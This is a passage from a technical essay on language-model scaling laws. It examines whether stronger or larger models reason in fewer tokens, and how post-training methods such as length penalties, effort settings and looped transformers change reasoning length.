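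In the loss version, the push towards smaller models weakens as k grows. The term responsible, g × G/kᵍ, shrinks because the hundredth sample adds less than the second. Smaller models are attractive because they allow more samples, which matters most when the inference budget covers only one or two from the larger model. The effect seems to be weak in practice, as Roberts and colleagues found the recommended overtraining fairly stable across the inference budgets they tried.

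Their most extreme forecast, which extends to 10²⁵ training operations, assumes a fixed inference budget of 140 billion operations per token, enough for one forward pass of a model with 70 billion parameters. At 10²⁵ operations, Chinchilla's rule would give a model with about 290 billion parameters, which is too large to run even once within this budget. A developer who increased training compute that much would probably increase the inference budget too, so part of the forecast overtraining comes from keeping that budget fixed.

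The forecast also goes five and a half orders of magnitude beyond the largest training run in the data. Work on a different set of models suggests that this is too far. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, fitted pass@k to training compute C with

−log(pass@k) = E₀ + C₀/Cᵅ

and let all three constants change with k. They used eight Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, saved at several points in training, and 128 problems each from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH. Then they hid the most expensive model and predicted its score from cheaper ones. With up to 100 samples per problem, the prediction was reliable only if the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the hidden one. With 10,000 samples they needed models within 1.5 orders.

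Fits were more stable when they used the probability that a model gives to a correct worked solution written by a person. These fits stabilized even when the models used five orders of magnitude less compute than the held-out model, although their predictions were about as accurate as the others.

The fits also show how sampling changes the value of training. On GSM8K, α rises from 0.12 with one sample to about 0.38 with 10,000. Ten times the training compute therefore cuts the part of −log(pass@k) that training can reduce by a factor of 1.3 with one sample and 2.4 with 10,000. The floor E₀ falls from about 2 with one sample to zero by 100 samples. A floor of 2 would mean that no amount of pre-training could raise single-sample accuracy above 14%, but far stronger models have long exceeded that, so the estimate applies to little beyond the Pythia models.

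The loss version of T² keeps A, B and their exponents the same for every k, which is a problem because α changes with k. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports the same kind of interaction on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, where each additional sample helped more when the model had more training compute. This supports Epoch AI's 2023 assumption that stronger models have steeper sampling curves, rather than the constant shift that Brown and colleagues saw. The accuracy version of T² allows for such an interaction, but its predictions were worse than the loss version's.

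Schaeffer and colleagues also calculated what a developer loses by departing from the best model size. Their result appears to contradict T², but it compares models given the same number of samples, not the same inference compute. If size and data have equal exponents, a model with a tenth of the best number of parameters and ten times the training tokens does as well with 10,000 samples on GSM8K as a well-proportioned model trained with about 6% of the compute. The comparison doesn't account for the smaller model needing only a tenth of the compute to generate its samples. Schaeffer and colleagues set out to predict scores, and left open which model a developer with a fixed inference budget should train.

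### After post-training

Roberts and colleagues tested whether overtrained models keep their advantage after post-training by fine-tuning their models on questions and answers from three of the benchmarks. They did this in two versions, training the models to predict either the answer alone or both the question and the answer. The overtrained models still scored higher in all six comparisons. The best ratio of tokens to parameters moved back a little towards Chinchilla's, which fits earlier evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

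On SciQ, the overtrained model's relative lead shrank as both models improved. Before fine-tuning, it scored 1.2% and the comparison model 0.22%, a ratio of more than five to one. The scores were 56.1% and 29.0% with the first kind of fine-tuning, and 66.8% and 57.6% with the second, a ratio of less than 1.2 to one. This is what one would expect if much of the original gap came from very low scores.

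Both kinds of fine-tuning teach a model to imitate given answers, whereas the reinforcement learning behind o1 and R1 teaches it to reason at length. Post-training can also make samples more alike, so drawing more of them helps less. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* found that longer training on example answers can lower the chance that at least one of many samples is right, and in Shen and colleagues' chess experiment reinforcement learning barely changed pass@16. When a listener raised the same concern at a talk by Roberts, transcribed in Snorkel AI's *Train-to-Test (T²) Scaling Laws* (2026), Roberts replied that the T² laws do not model how much compute to put into post-training, and that this might be the next paper.

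### Small models with many samples, or large models with short answers

Under T², the best model is small, trained for a long time and sampled many times. This partly fits the hope that stronger pre-training will cut token use, because overtraining a model of a given size raises the chance that each sample is right, so the model needs fewer samples. People who hope for this often have larger models in mind, but T² is evidence against getting the improvement by adding parameters, at least on short questions.

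Larger models are at a particular disadvantage in this setup because the training budget is fixed. A model with ten times the parameters is trained on a tenth as much text, and by the break-even rule it has to use less than a tenth as many test-time tokens to save compute.

Answer length probably matters a great deal. In the first table of this section, the 7-billion-parameter model has a loss 0.036 higher than the 70-billion-parameter model after the same training compute. If that gap holds on the text of an answer, the smaller model's chance of writing a particular ten-token answer is about 70% of the larger model's, and ten times as many samples more than make up for it. At 64 tokens, the extra samples only just make up for the gap. At 500 tokens, the smaller model's chance is about 60 million times lower. This calculation exaggerates the smaller model's disadvantage in long reasoning,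 where many different texts lead to a right answer, but it shows why results for one-word answers may not carry over to longer ones.

T² cannot settle the matter, since every sample in it has the same length. If a larger model solved a problem in a quarter of the tokens, the laws would not reflect the saving. They also don't cover a model that uses its tokens on one long chain of thought, in which each step builds on the last. Independent samples all start from the beginning, so 27 of them allow no more serial work than one. Snorkel AI presents the result as a reason to overtrain reasoning models, although none of the 106 models generated any reasoning.

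A small model can still have many layers, however, and the number of layers affects how many steps a model can do in one pass. Chinchilla has 80 layers, the same as Gopher, but fewer parameters because its layers are narrower. None of these experiments varied depth and width separately, so they don't show which of the two repeated sampling can replace.

The assumption that a checker can recognise a right answer also matters, because the inference budget includes nothing for checking. The small model needs checking most, since it has 27 samples to sort through. Roberts said in the talk that the analysis assumes a single correct answer per question, which is why the tests use simple datasets. Among practical uses, programming tasks with automatic tests come closest to these conditions, but they have many correct answers.

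Developers do overtrain their small models heavily, for whatever reason.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 290 |
| Gemma 7B | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 860 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| LFM2.5-350M | 350 million | 28 trillion | 80,000 |

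The last of these, from Liquid AI, came out on the day Roberts and colleagues finished their paper, and Roberts pointed out that it lies near the T² forecast. With the same training compute, the rule of 20 would have produced a model of about 22 billion parameters. The match is weak evidence for the laws, because a company may build a small model so that each answer takes little compute, without planning to draw many samples.

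There is not enough text to train large models this way. At the 3,100 tokens per parameter of the LAMBADA example, a model with 70 billion parameters would need about 217 trillion tokens, roughly twenty times what a typical pre-training run uses. Repeating the text helps only partly. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) found that repeated tokens keep reducing the part of the loss due to limited data, but they also cause overfitting, and the damage from overfitting grows faster than the number of repetitions.

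## Measurements of reasoning length across model sizes

The T² laws assume that small and large models write answers of the same length. That assumption fails if version 2 of the claim is right, because a stronger base model would then reach the same accuracy in fewer tokens. A direct test needs problems of controlled difficulty, models that differ in little except strength, and a count of the tokens each model writes. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) came closest to that design.

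### Five sizes of one model family

They tested the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models. DeepSeek made these by distillation, training existing Qwen models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 70 billion on the output of its full R1 model, which has 671 billion. Each of the four tasks has a size n that sets its difficulty:

- adding n whole numbers between 0 and 100
- deciding whether a string of n brackets of three types is properly nested
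- deciding whether a string of n binary digits has an even or odd number of 1s (parity)
- finding the item at a given position in a list of n numbers (index)

Laber and colleagues used 100 random problems at each of twelve sizes from 2 to 500. They stopped every answer at 75,000 tokens and counted unfinished reasoning as wrong. They repeated the tests at three settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each token. The results below are for the recommended temperature, 0.6.

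They described accuracy on problems of size n with the formula

p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) × e^(−n/ν)

Accuracy starts at p₀ for the smallest problems and decays towards a floor, p∞. The scale ν is the problem size at which accuracy has fallen about 63% of the way from p₀ to p∞, so a model with a larger ν can solve larger problems. Laber and colleagues assumed that ν grows as a power of the number of parameters, with some random deviation for each model. They estimated the constants with a Bayesian method, which gives an average and a range of plausible values (a credible interval) for each constant.

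On addition, ν rose from 26 for the smallest model to 363 for the largest. It grew with parameter count raised to an estimated power of 0.69 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.85), so a model with ten times the parameters can handle problems about five times as large.

The evidence is weaker for brackets and parity, which have only two possible answers. Large models got about half of the longest bracket problems right, no better than guessing, while small ones often failed to give an answer. A formula with a separate floor for each model therefore fits both tasks much better. With that formula, the power falls to 0.07 for brackets and 0.25 for parity, and both intervals include zero. Some of the larger models' apparent advantage on these tasks comes from finishing their answers and guessing.

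For reasoning length, Laber and colleagues averaged the tokens in correct answers and fitted

length = A × (n/118)^α

where 118 is the geometric mean of the twelve sizes. A is therefore the fitted length for a problem of size 118, and α describes how fast the length grows with problem size. If larger models reasoned more efficiently, A would fall as the number of parameters rose. The table gives A in tokens. The last column gives the factor by which the fitted trend multiplies A for ten times the parameters, with its 95% interval.

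| Task | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 32B | 70B | Ten times the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 15,300 | 3,300 | 11,600 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 0.85 (0.32 to 2.6) |
| Brackets | 3,900 | 4,200 | 5,300 | 5,200 | 6,100 | 1.3 (0.93 to 1.8) |
| Index | 4,700 | 1,800 | 3,500 | 2,200 | 4,400 | 0.93 (0.48 to 1.8) |
| Parity | 8,300 | 4,900 | 6,500 | 1,400 | 7,700 | 0.71 (0.32 to 1.6) |

Three of the tasks show no steady trend, and on brackets the larger models used slightly more tokens. The differences between individual models are much larger than any effect of size. On addition, for example, the 7-billion-parameter model used less than a third as many tokens as the 14-billion-parameter model.

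These results are strong evidence against version 3 of the claim, at least for successful answers in this family. A model with ten times the parameters would have to cut tokens by more than a factor of ten to save compute, but even the most favourable end of any interval, across all tasks and temperatures, is a cut of only about a factor of four. Version 2 remains open, because the intervals include everything from a threefold cut in tokens to more than a doubling. Five models that vary this erratically are not enough to detect a moderate saving.

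The models could have written less. Under the idealised limits that Tomlinson and colleagues studied, index and parity do not require longer reasoning for larger problems, yet these models wrote thousands of tokens to find one item in a list of about 118. Length grew more slowly than problem size on every task, with α between 0.41 and 0.89, so doubling the size made answers 1.3 to 1.9 times as long. Laber and colleagues suggest that the models may add several numbers at once without writing out each sum.

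### Students of one teacher

All five models learned to reason by imitating R1. Imitation training makes the teacher's text more probable, including its checks and detours, so it would not have rewarded a 70-billion-parameter student for combining steps, even if the student could reason in a third of the tokens. Laber and colleagues mention the different base models and tokenizers (the programs that divide text into tokens) as possible confounds, and suggest that post-training does not usually reward brevity. They do not discuss whether the students copied R1's length. Any copying was inexact, since the students' lengths on parity differ by almost a factor of six.

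Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *When More is Less* that accuracy rises with reasoning length up to a point and then falls. The best length increases with task difficulty and decreases with model capability, which suggests that imitation hides a real effect of model size on reasoning length. They point out that this conflicts with the common practice of reusing the same reasoning texts in supervised training. Nadgir and colleagues describe these experiments as showing that larger, more capable models make the fewest errors after fine-tuning on shorter reasoning. If so, reasoning as long as R1's is probably too long for the largest students, and Laber and colleagues' test does not measure how briefly those models could reason.

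The largest model is also the only Llama model, with different pre-training data and a different tokenizer from the four Qwen models. A tokenizer that packs several digits into one token makes the same arithmetic take fewer tokens. A straight line through the Qwen models alone, on logarithmic scales, slopes downwards on three of the four tasks. Ten times the parameters goes with about half the tokens on addition, a third on parity and 60% on index, but about 30% more on brackets. Four scattered points cannot establish a trend, but they show that the flat result depends on including the Llama model.

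### The selection trap

Averaging length over only correct answers keeps short wrong answers from lowering the average, but it can distort comparisons between models of different strength because they solve different problems. Suppose a test has five easy problems and five hard ones. A weak model solves only the easy ones, using 1,000 tokens on each. A strong model solves all ten, using 800 tokens on each easy problem and 7,200 on each hard one. The weak model would have needed 9,000 tokens to solve each hard problem. The strong model therefore needs 20% fewer tokens on every problem, but its average over correct answers is 4,000 tokens, compared with 1,000 for the weak model.

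*Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity* (2025) plots reasoning tokens against puzzle size. The lines for R1 and o3-mini have very similar slopes. The trend for QwQ-32B-Preview, a weaker model from the Qwen team, is unclear, probably because it solved few of the larger puzzles.

Comparing models at the same problem size, as Laber and colleagues did, removes most of this bias. A second bias remains because attempts at the same problem vary in length, and shorter ones are more often right. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared several answers to each question. On mathematics benchmarks, choosing the shortest answer instead of a random one raised accuracy by an average of 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark. Choosing the longest lowered it by 5.4 to 18.8 points. *SEER* (2025) found the same pattern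 in three of the R1 students. On one programming problem, the 7-billion-parameter model's median length was 9,489 tokens for failed answers and 8,296 for successful ones. On an easier problem, failed answers averaged 2,037 tokens and successful ones 850.

Suppose that, for each of two models, half the attempts are 5,000 tokens long and half are 15,000. The weak model gets 40% of the short attempts and 10% of the long ones right. The strong model gets 95% and 90% right. If we count only correct answers, the weak model averages 7,000 tokens and the strong one about 9,900, so the strong model appears to use about 40% more tokens even though both wrote the same amount.

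This bias probably affects the results of Laber and colleagues. Their smallest model almost never solves an addition problem with 100 numbers, so its average length at that size comes from a few lucky attempts, while the largest model's average includes most of its attempts. The bias may also explain part of the slow growth in length, because on large problems long attempts fail more often and the limit of 75,000 tokens removes the longest ones. Laber and colleagues call for more research on the effect of counting only correct answers.

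Including wrong answers in the average also distorts the comparison. A weak model fails more often and its failures tend to be long, so the stronger model looks briefer even if their successful answers are equally long. *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (2026) compares token counts only where two methods' accuracies are within five percentage points. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) separates three causes of inefficiency: a model may run out of tokens before it finishes, finish with a wrong answer, or write more than the work requires. Better pre-training could plausibly reduce all three, but an average over correct answers measures only the last.

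### Counting failed attempts

The tokens needed to get a correct answer include those used in failed attempts. The estimates of Laber and colleagues allow a rough calculation of this total for addition. The calculation assumes that accuracy falls from 100% towards zero as problems grow, failed attempts are as long as successful ones, and a checker recognises the right sum, so the model can try until it succeeds.

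| Numbers to add | Model | Chance per attempt | Tokens per attempt | Tokens per right answer | Operations per right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.5B | 15% | 8,000 | 53,000 | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| 50 | 70B | 87% | 6,000 | 6,900 | 9.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| 100 | 1.5B | 2% | 13,500 | 600,000 | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 70B | 76% | 8,400 | 11,000 | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ |

With 50 numbers, the large model needs about an eighth of the small model's tokens but six times its compute. With 100 numbers, it needs about a fiftieth of the tokens and slightly less compute. Its advantage keeps growing on longer problems because the small model's chance of success falls much faster. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but the large model would save tokens even if its successful answers were as long as the small model's.

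The theories predict this pattern for long problems with frequent mistakes, where a stronger model saves tokens mainly by failing less often. Version 2 can therefore be true of the tokens per right answer even if the length of a successful answer does not change with model size. In practice, few people would run a model 50 times to add 100 numbers. They would choose a model that usually succeeds, so the saving matters most near the limit of what a small model can do.

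### Reinforcement learning and ordinary models

In *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?*, researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to models from three families, without a shared teacher. They used Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 base models with up to 7 and 8 billion parameters, respectively, and instruction-tuned Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion. The training problems came from GSM8K and MATH, and a fixed rule scored the answers. Average response length stabilized during training, at shorter lengths for larger models within each family. Five reinforcement-learning algorithms led to similar lengths for the same model and task, while harder problems led to longer responses.

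This is the best support for version 2 within single families, because each model could find its own length. However, training lasted at most 50 steps, and responses were limited to 2,048 tokens, or about 8,200 for Qwen3. The researchers did not match the models' accuracy. If the average includes wrong answers, as averages during reinforcement learning usually do, small models' average responses are longer partly because those models fail more often. The larger models may therefore have used fewer tokens because they failed less often, reasoned more briefly, or both.

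Ordinary models show the opposite pattern, with larger models writing longer answers. In *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint* (2025), Qwen models solved GSM8K problems step by step with a 4,096-token limit. The 7-billion-parameter model's median answer was 14.6% shorter than the 14-billion-parameter model's, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model also used fewer tokens than the 3-billion-parameter model. On tasks that adapt text to a particular user, *Reasoning Meets Personalization* (2025) reports that larger ordinary models wrote slightly longer responses than smaller ones, while larger reasoning models wrote shorter ones. However, such tasks often have no single correct answer, so shorter output is not necessarily more efficient.

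One explanation is that ordinary models write for a reader, and a more capable model may explain more. Reasoning models use tokens to find the answer, so they would have more tokens to cut as they become more capable. None of these comparisons tests this explanation directly.

Post-training can change reasoning length far more than model size does. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 78.9% on basic mathematics with an average of 379 tokens. Phi-4-reasoning, which Microsoft made by further training Phi-4, used 16 times as many tokens (6,066) and scored 72.2%. When the testers limited it to 1,024 tokens, its score fell to 53.5%, so it could not simply shorten its reasoning to fit.

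Comparing models with different post-training provides little evidence about pre-training. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 was the most accurate model on the graded puzzles and used the fewest tokens, but the competing models came from companies with their own training methods.

Researchers could reduce the effect of post-training by comparing models' best reasoning lengths instead of their usual ones. *Critical Thinking* (2025) found that each combination of model and task has a "critical length" at which answers are most likely to be right. Its models include ones distilled from R1, with 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters. The critical length still depends on how a model learned to reason, but it is less sensitive than the usual length to a habit of writing too much.

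### More pre-training at the same size

None of these experiments separates the effect of model size from the effect of more or better training text. The cleanest test would be to give identical post-training to checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of pre-training) and compare how many tokens they need to reach the same accuracy.

Shen and colleagues gave 14 checkpoints of their 1-billion-parameter mathematics model the same supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions and the same reinforcement learning. They drew 16 answers to every test problem and reported how accuracy depends on pre-training, but not how many tokens the answers took. Counting the tokens per correct answer would be a small addition to the experiment and would give the first direct measurement of how token efficiency depends on pre-training at a fixed model size.

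Shen and colleagues examined the written reasoning of two chess models, with 20 and 50 million parameters, pre-trained with the same amount of compute. During reinforcement learning, both models considered more alternative moves, and the quality of the candidate moves improved. They did not look further ahead, and solutions that required more than five moves remained difficult. If better pre-training also improved the candidate moves, a model might need to consider fewer of them, but the study did not test this by comparing reasoning lengths across checkpoints.

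### When writing the steps makes answers worse

Shortening written reasoning is only worthwhile where the reasoning helps. In *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), William Tong, Ege Çakar and Cengiz Pehlevan at Harvard tested when it helps, using 23 million statements in propositional logic, which combines simple statements with words such as "and", "or" and "if". Each statement comes with a proof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

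One study fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models of several sizes, one that answered "true" or "false" immediately and one that wrote a proof first. Both versions were trained on statements with proofs up to the median length, then tested on statements that needed longer proofs. The study's title compares the shapes of tasks to loaves of bread. A boule, a round loaf, is a task with many different problems that take few steps each, and a baguette is a task with little variety and long chains of steps.

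| Family of statements | Variety | Proof length | Better on longer proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any statement | Greatest | Mostly short | Writing the proof |
| Only "if … then" | Great | Mostly short | Writing the proof |
| Whether a statement appears in a list joined by "or" | Least | Moderate | Answering at once |
| Whether pigeons must share a hole | Small | Longest | Answering at once |

On the pigeon problems, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored up to 50 percentage points higher when it answered immediately than when it wrote a proof. On the two varied problem families, writing proofs helped larger models most. Tong and colleagues found the same reversal in all three model families. Models that wrote proofs made fewer ordinary mistakes, but on long problems they often kept writing and never gave an answer.

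The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a summary by Tong and Çakar, attributes the failures to long reasoning that dilutes the information needed for the answer. The evidence comes from a simpler task, in which a one-layer transformer learned which symbols follow from which in several separate chains, then had to compare symbols further apart than any in training. The longest chain it could learn grew in proportion to the network's width when it answered directly, but only as the square root of the width when it wrote out the chain first. With more chains, accuracy on the longer distances stayed high for answers with written steps, while for direct answers it fell with the square of the number of chains. Tong and colleagues warn that the logic models may fail for a different reason, since those models mostly failed by not stopping.

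If the result carries over to large models, stronger pre-training could remove the need for written reasoning on narrow, repetitive tasks, even ones with many steps. On varied tasks, a larger model would still benefit from writing out its reasoning. Tong and colleagues think many real problems are both varied and long, and that improving long reasoning is more promising for these problems than having models answer at once.

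The proofs came from a fixed search procedure, including its dead ends, so models of every size imitated the same long text, as R1's students did. This matters most for the pigeon problems. In the version Tong and colleagues used, each pigeon may enter only certain holes, and the proofs can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. But deciding whether every pigeon can have its own hole is a matching problem, which well-known algorithms solve quickly. The models that wrote proofs were therefore learning a much longer method than necessary. Tong and colleagues used no reinforcement learning, which might have let a model find a shorter one.

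## Experiments that shorten reasoning without better pre-training

The models distilled from R1 wrote long outputs partly because R1 did. Post-training affects length in other ways too, and it can halve the tokens a model uses without changing the base model. If a new model solves the same problems with fewer tokens than its predecessor, the cause may be better pre-training, different post-training, or more compute per token.

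### How reinforcement learning changes length

R1's reward did not depend on the reasoning text. Raschka notes that DeepSeek had tried to use that text as a training signal but found that this did not help. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that when only the final answer counts, a correct one earns the same reward with 2,000 tokens as with 50. Reinforcement learning often lengthens reasoning even though such a reward does not favour length.

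*Anti-Length Shift* (2026) tracked problems that the model already solved on every attempt. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, starting from the same base model, both made the answers longer. This is surprising for reinforcement learning, because every answer to such a problem earns the same reward, so the reward does not directly favor changing any of them. According to the paper, training on hard problems makes the model write more of the words that open a new stretch of reasoning, and this change spreads to easy problems because the same parameters produce all the answers.

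In *Ring-Zero* (2026), Tang, Cao and colleagues saw the same growth, which they call "length inertia", when they applied reinforcement learning directly to two base models from the Chinese company Ant Group. They report that raising the limit on answer length from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens made answers nearly twice as long and barely raised the reward. Part of the cause was that the training software gave every token the same weight in the first stage, so a correct answer of 10,000 tokens could change the model about ten times as much as one of 1,000. When they divided each answer's contribution by its length, average length stayed flat.

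Reinforcement learning does not always lengthen successful reasoning. In a run with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that correct answers stayed roughly the same length while wrong ones got longer. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that answers often get much shorter early in training, even without a length penalty. The effect probably depends on the starting model, because a base model that writes short answers can still lengthen them, while a model distilled from R1 already writes more than it needs to.

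A distilled model can learn to reason at length like its teacher without gaining the teacher's ability. Arora and Zanette, in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025), first trained two small Qwen models on the output of QwQ-32B-Preview. After this training, the models wrote much longer reasoning and scored worse on MATH and AIME. Mistral reported a milder problem in *Ministral 3* (2026). Adding more long reasoning texts to the fine-tuning data improved scores in science and mathematics, but also made the chat model backtrack and reflect excessively.

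A developer can use the same mechanism to shorten reasoning. After the first stage of reinforcement learning, Tang and colleagues drew several answers to each problem, kept the shortest correct one and had the model delete the parts it classified as redundant. They then trained the original base model on these texts, leaving its pre-training unchanged. The output became much more concise, and the larger model's score on the 2026 AIME rose from 84.2% to 88.1%.

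### A length penalty, step by step

The simplest way to shorten reasoning is to include length in the reward. Arora and Zanette did this with two of R1's students, which have 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Their reward for an answer is

reward = correct × (1 − α × f)

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The length score f lies between 0 and 1:

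f = σ((length − mean) / standard deviation)

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that equals 0.5 at zero. The mean and standard deviation come from the model's correct answers to the same problem, so a hard problem that needs 10,000 tokens is not penalized more than an easy one that needs 500.

At each training step, the software draws eight answers to each of 32 problems and calculates their rewards. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other seven answers to the same problem. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable.

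Suppose α is 0.2 and the model gives four correct answers of 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 7,000 tokens. The second-to-last column gives the advantage if the other four answers are wrong, and the last column gives it if they are correct and have the same four lengths.

| Answer | f | Reward | Advantage, four of eight correct | Advantage, all eight correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 0.26 | 0.95 | +0.57 | +0.05 |
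| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 0.37 | 0.93 | +0.54 | +0.03 |
| Correct, 4,000 tokens | 0.50 | 0.90 | +0.51 | 0.00 |
| Correct, 7,000 tokens | 0.83 | 0.83 | +0.44 | −0.08 |
| Wrong, any length | none | 0 | −0.52 | none |

The length penalty acts mainly on problems the model already solves reliably, which are the ones where ordinary reinforcement learning lets length drift upwards. If the model always solves a problem, its answers differ in reward only by length, so training discourages the long ones. On problems the model often fails, training makes even the longest correct answer more probable, because correctness affects the reward far more than length does.

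Arora and Zanette trained on about 3,200 mathematics problems for 100 steps, which took about 20 hours. With α at 0.1, the 7-billion-parameter model's average response length on MATH fell from about 4,000 to 2,800 tokens, and its accuracy fell by about one percentage point. With α at 0.2, its average response length on the 2024 AIME fell from about 14,000 to 9,000 tokens, and its accuracy fell by about two percentage points.

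The penalty produced only part of that saving. On AIME, the model trained with α at 0.2 used 22% fewer tokens than one trained with α at zero, so ordinary reinforcement learning alone would have cut the length to about 11,500 tokens. On the much easier GSM8K, the penalty cut token use by 77%, which fits the pattern in the table.

The method can easily shorten reasoning at the expense of accuracy. At α = 0.4, length fell quickly and accuracy dropped more than at lower settings. Many reinforcement-learning programs divide the advantages by their standard deviation. If all eight answers are correct, that step cancels α, so a tiny penalty has the same effect as a large one. When Arora and Zanette tried this normalization, accuracy collapsed along with length.

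The experiment also shows how misleading a comparison of token counts can be. Before any penalty, the 7-billion-parameter student averaged about 4,000 tokens on MATH and scored 93%, while the 1.5-billion-parameter one averaged about 5,200 and scored 84.5%. Arora and Zanette take this as a sign that larger models use tokens more efficiently. But the larger model, at almost five times the size, used only 23% fewer tokens, and a day of extra post-training then cut its token use by 30%.

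### How much a penalty can remove

Later papers report larger savings. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) penalizes each reasoning step more the less it raises the probability of the correct answer. This cut length by 56.3% on average and raised accuracy by 4.3%. NVIDIA's *DLER* (2025) reports reducing length by more than 70% by cutting answers off at a limit during training and adjusting the reinforcement learning in several ways.

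*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters matched the accuracy of one with 4 billion, 62.7% against 61.9%, with 4.2 times fewer tokens. Only the larger model had been trained to shorten its reasoning, so this comparison is weak evidence for version 2 of the claim. The same training made answers 1.8 to 4.2 times shorter in every model tested, with almost no loss of accuracy. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, went from 5,890 tokens to 2,023 and scored slightly higher.

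A crude length penalty can instead sharply reduce accuracy. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) subtracted 0.005 from the reward for every token that a 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote. On GSM8K, average length fell from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens and accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. Accuracy probably fell for two reasons. The penalty also applied to wrong answers, so on problems the model could not solve, it earned the most reward by writing as little as possible. And answers of 78 tokens contain little that a model can leave out, unlike answers of 4,000 tokens.

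The effect of a length penalty also depends on how strong the model is. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) found that its penalty shortened a 7-billion-parameter model's answers much more than a 1.5-billion-parameter model's. If stronger models generally have more to cut, their ability to answer in fewer tokens will not show until post-training rewards brevity. This may be one reason Laber and colleagues found no clear trend among the models distilled from R1.

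### Effort settings and opening words

A developer can also train one model to reason at several lengths. Tang and colleagues sorted their training problems into three levels of difficulty. Each level had its own length limit and its own system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's question. The model learned to match its reasoning to the prompt, so users can choose a level. The table gives the results for the larger model.

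| Setting | Average tokens | AIME 2026 | HMMT February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,353 | 68.8% | 52.5% |
| Medium | 8,085 | 90.8% | 74.1% |
| High | 20,817 | 91.4% | 78.4% |

On AIME, the model used 2.6 times as many tokens at high effort as at medium effort and scored 0.6 percentage points higher. An outsider who compared this model at medium effort with an older one at high effort could see a large token saving that came entirely from the effort setting. Training for three reasoning lengths at once also lowered the model's AIME score, which had been 92.5% before this stage.

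A model can need fewer tokens for a given accuracy without any further training. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) started the answers of the 7-billion-parameter base model Olmo 3 with a short cue built around the word "okay". Accuracy rose, and average length rose from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens. The extra length did not cause the gain, because some other openings led to answers about twice as long as the cue did and scored worse than no opening at all. The cue also raised accuracy at every token budget from 1,000 upwards, and it reached the level of a model trained with reinforcement learning at about half the budget.

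### Looped transformers

A model can also write fewer tokens by doing more computation for each one. An ordinary transformer runs each layer once per token, while a looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs some of its layers several times.

*One Model to Loop Them All* (2026) divides such a model into three blocks. An input block turns the text into an internal representation, h. A recurrent block then updates a state, s, a total of k times, with the same parameters each time:

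sᵢ = G(sᵢ₋₁, h), for i = 1 to k

An output block converts the final state into probabilities for the next token. If the developer trains the model with a range of values of k, users can choose k after training, much as they choose an effort setting. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which introduced the Ouro models, describes the successive states as a hidden chain of thought. The states refine the answer as written steps would, but the model doesn't output them as tokens.

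The 2N rule for compute per token no longer works, because it counts every parameter once. For a looped model the compute per token is about

2 × (input parameters + k × recurrent parameters + output parameters)

A model might have 1 billion parameters in the input block, 8 billion in the recurrent block and 1 billion in the output block. With one loop, a token takes 20 billion operations, and with four loops it takes 68 billion. If the extra loops cut the tokens for an answer from 10,000 to 5,000, the compute for that answer still rises by 70%.

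Titus (2026), in *Qwen 4 Is Looped!*, gives a small example from an individual developer's tests. Looping the layers of an open Qwen model halved its reasoning tokens without changing its accuracy on planning and bug-fixing tasks, but the model finished only about 9% faster.

Each loop adds compute to pre-training and reinforcement learning, as well as to reading the prompt and writing the answer (Ma, 2026, *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*). According to *Solve the Loop* (2026), looped models tend to need substantially more training compute than comparable ordinary ones. But they do more with the same parameters, and *Looped World Models* (2026) puts this gain at two to three times for Ouro. A looped model can therefore have a lower loss than an ordinary model of the same size while using more compute per token, as a larger model would.

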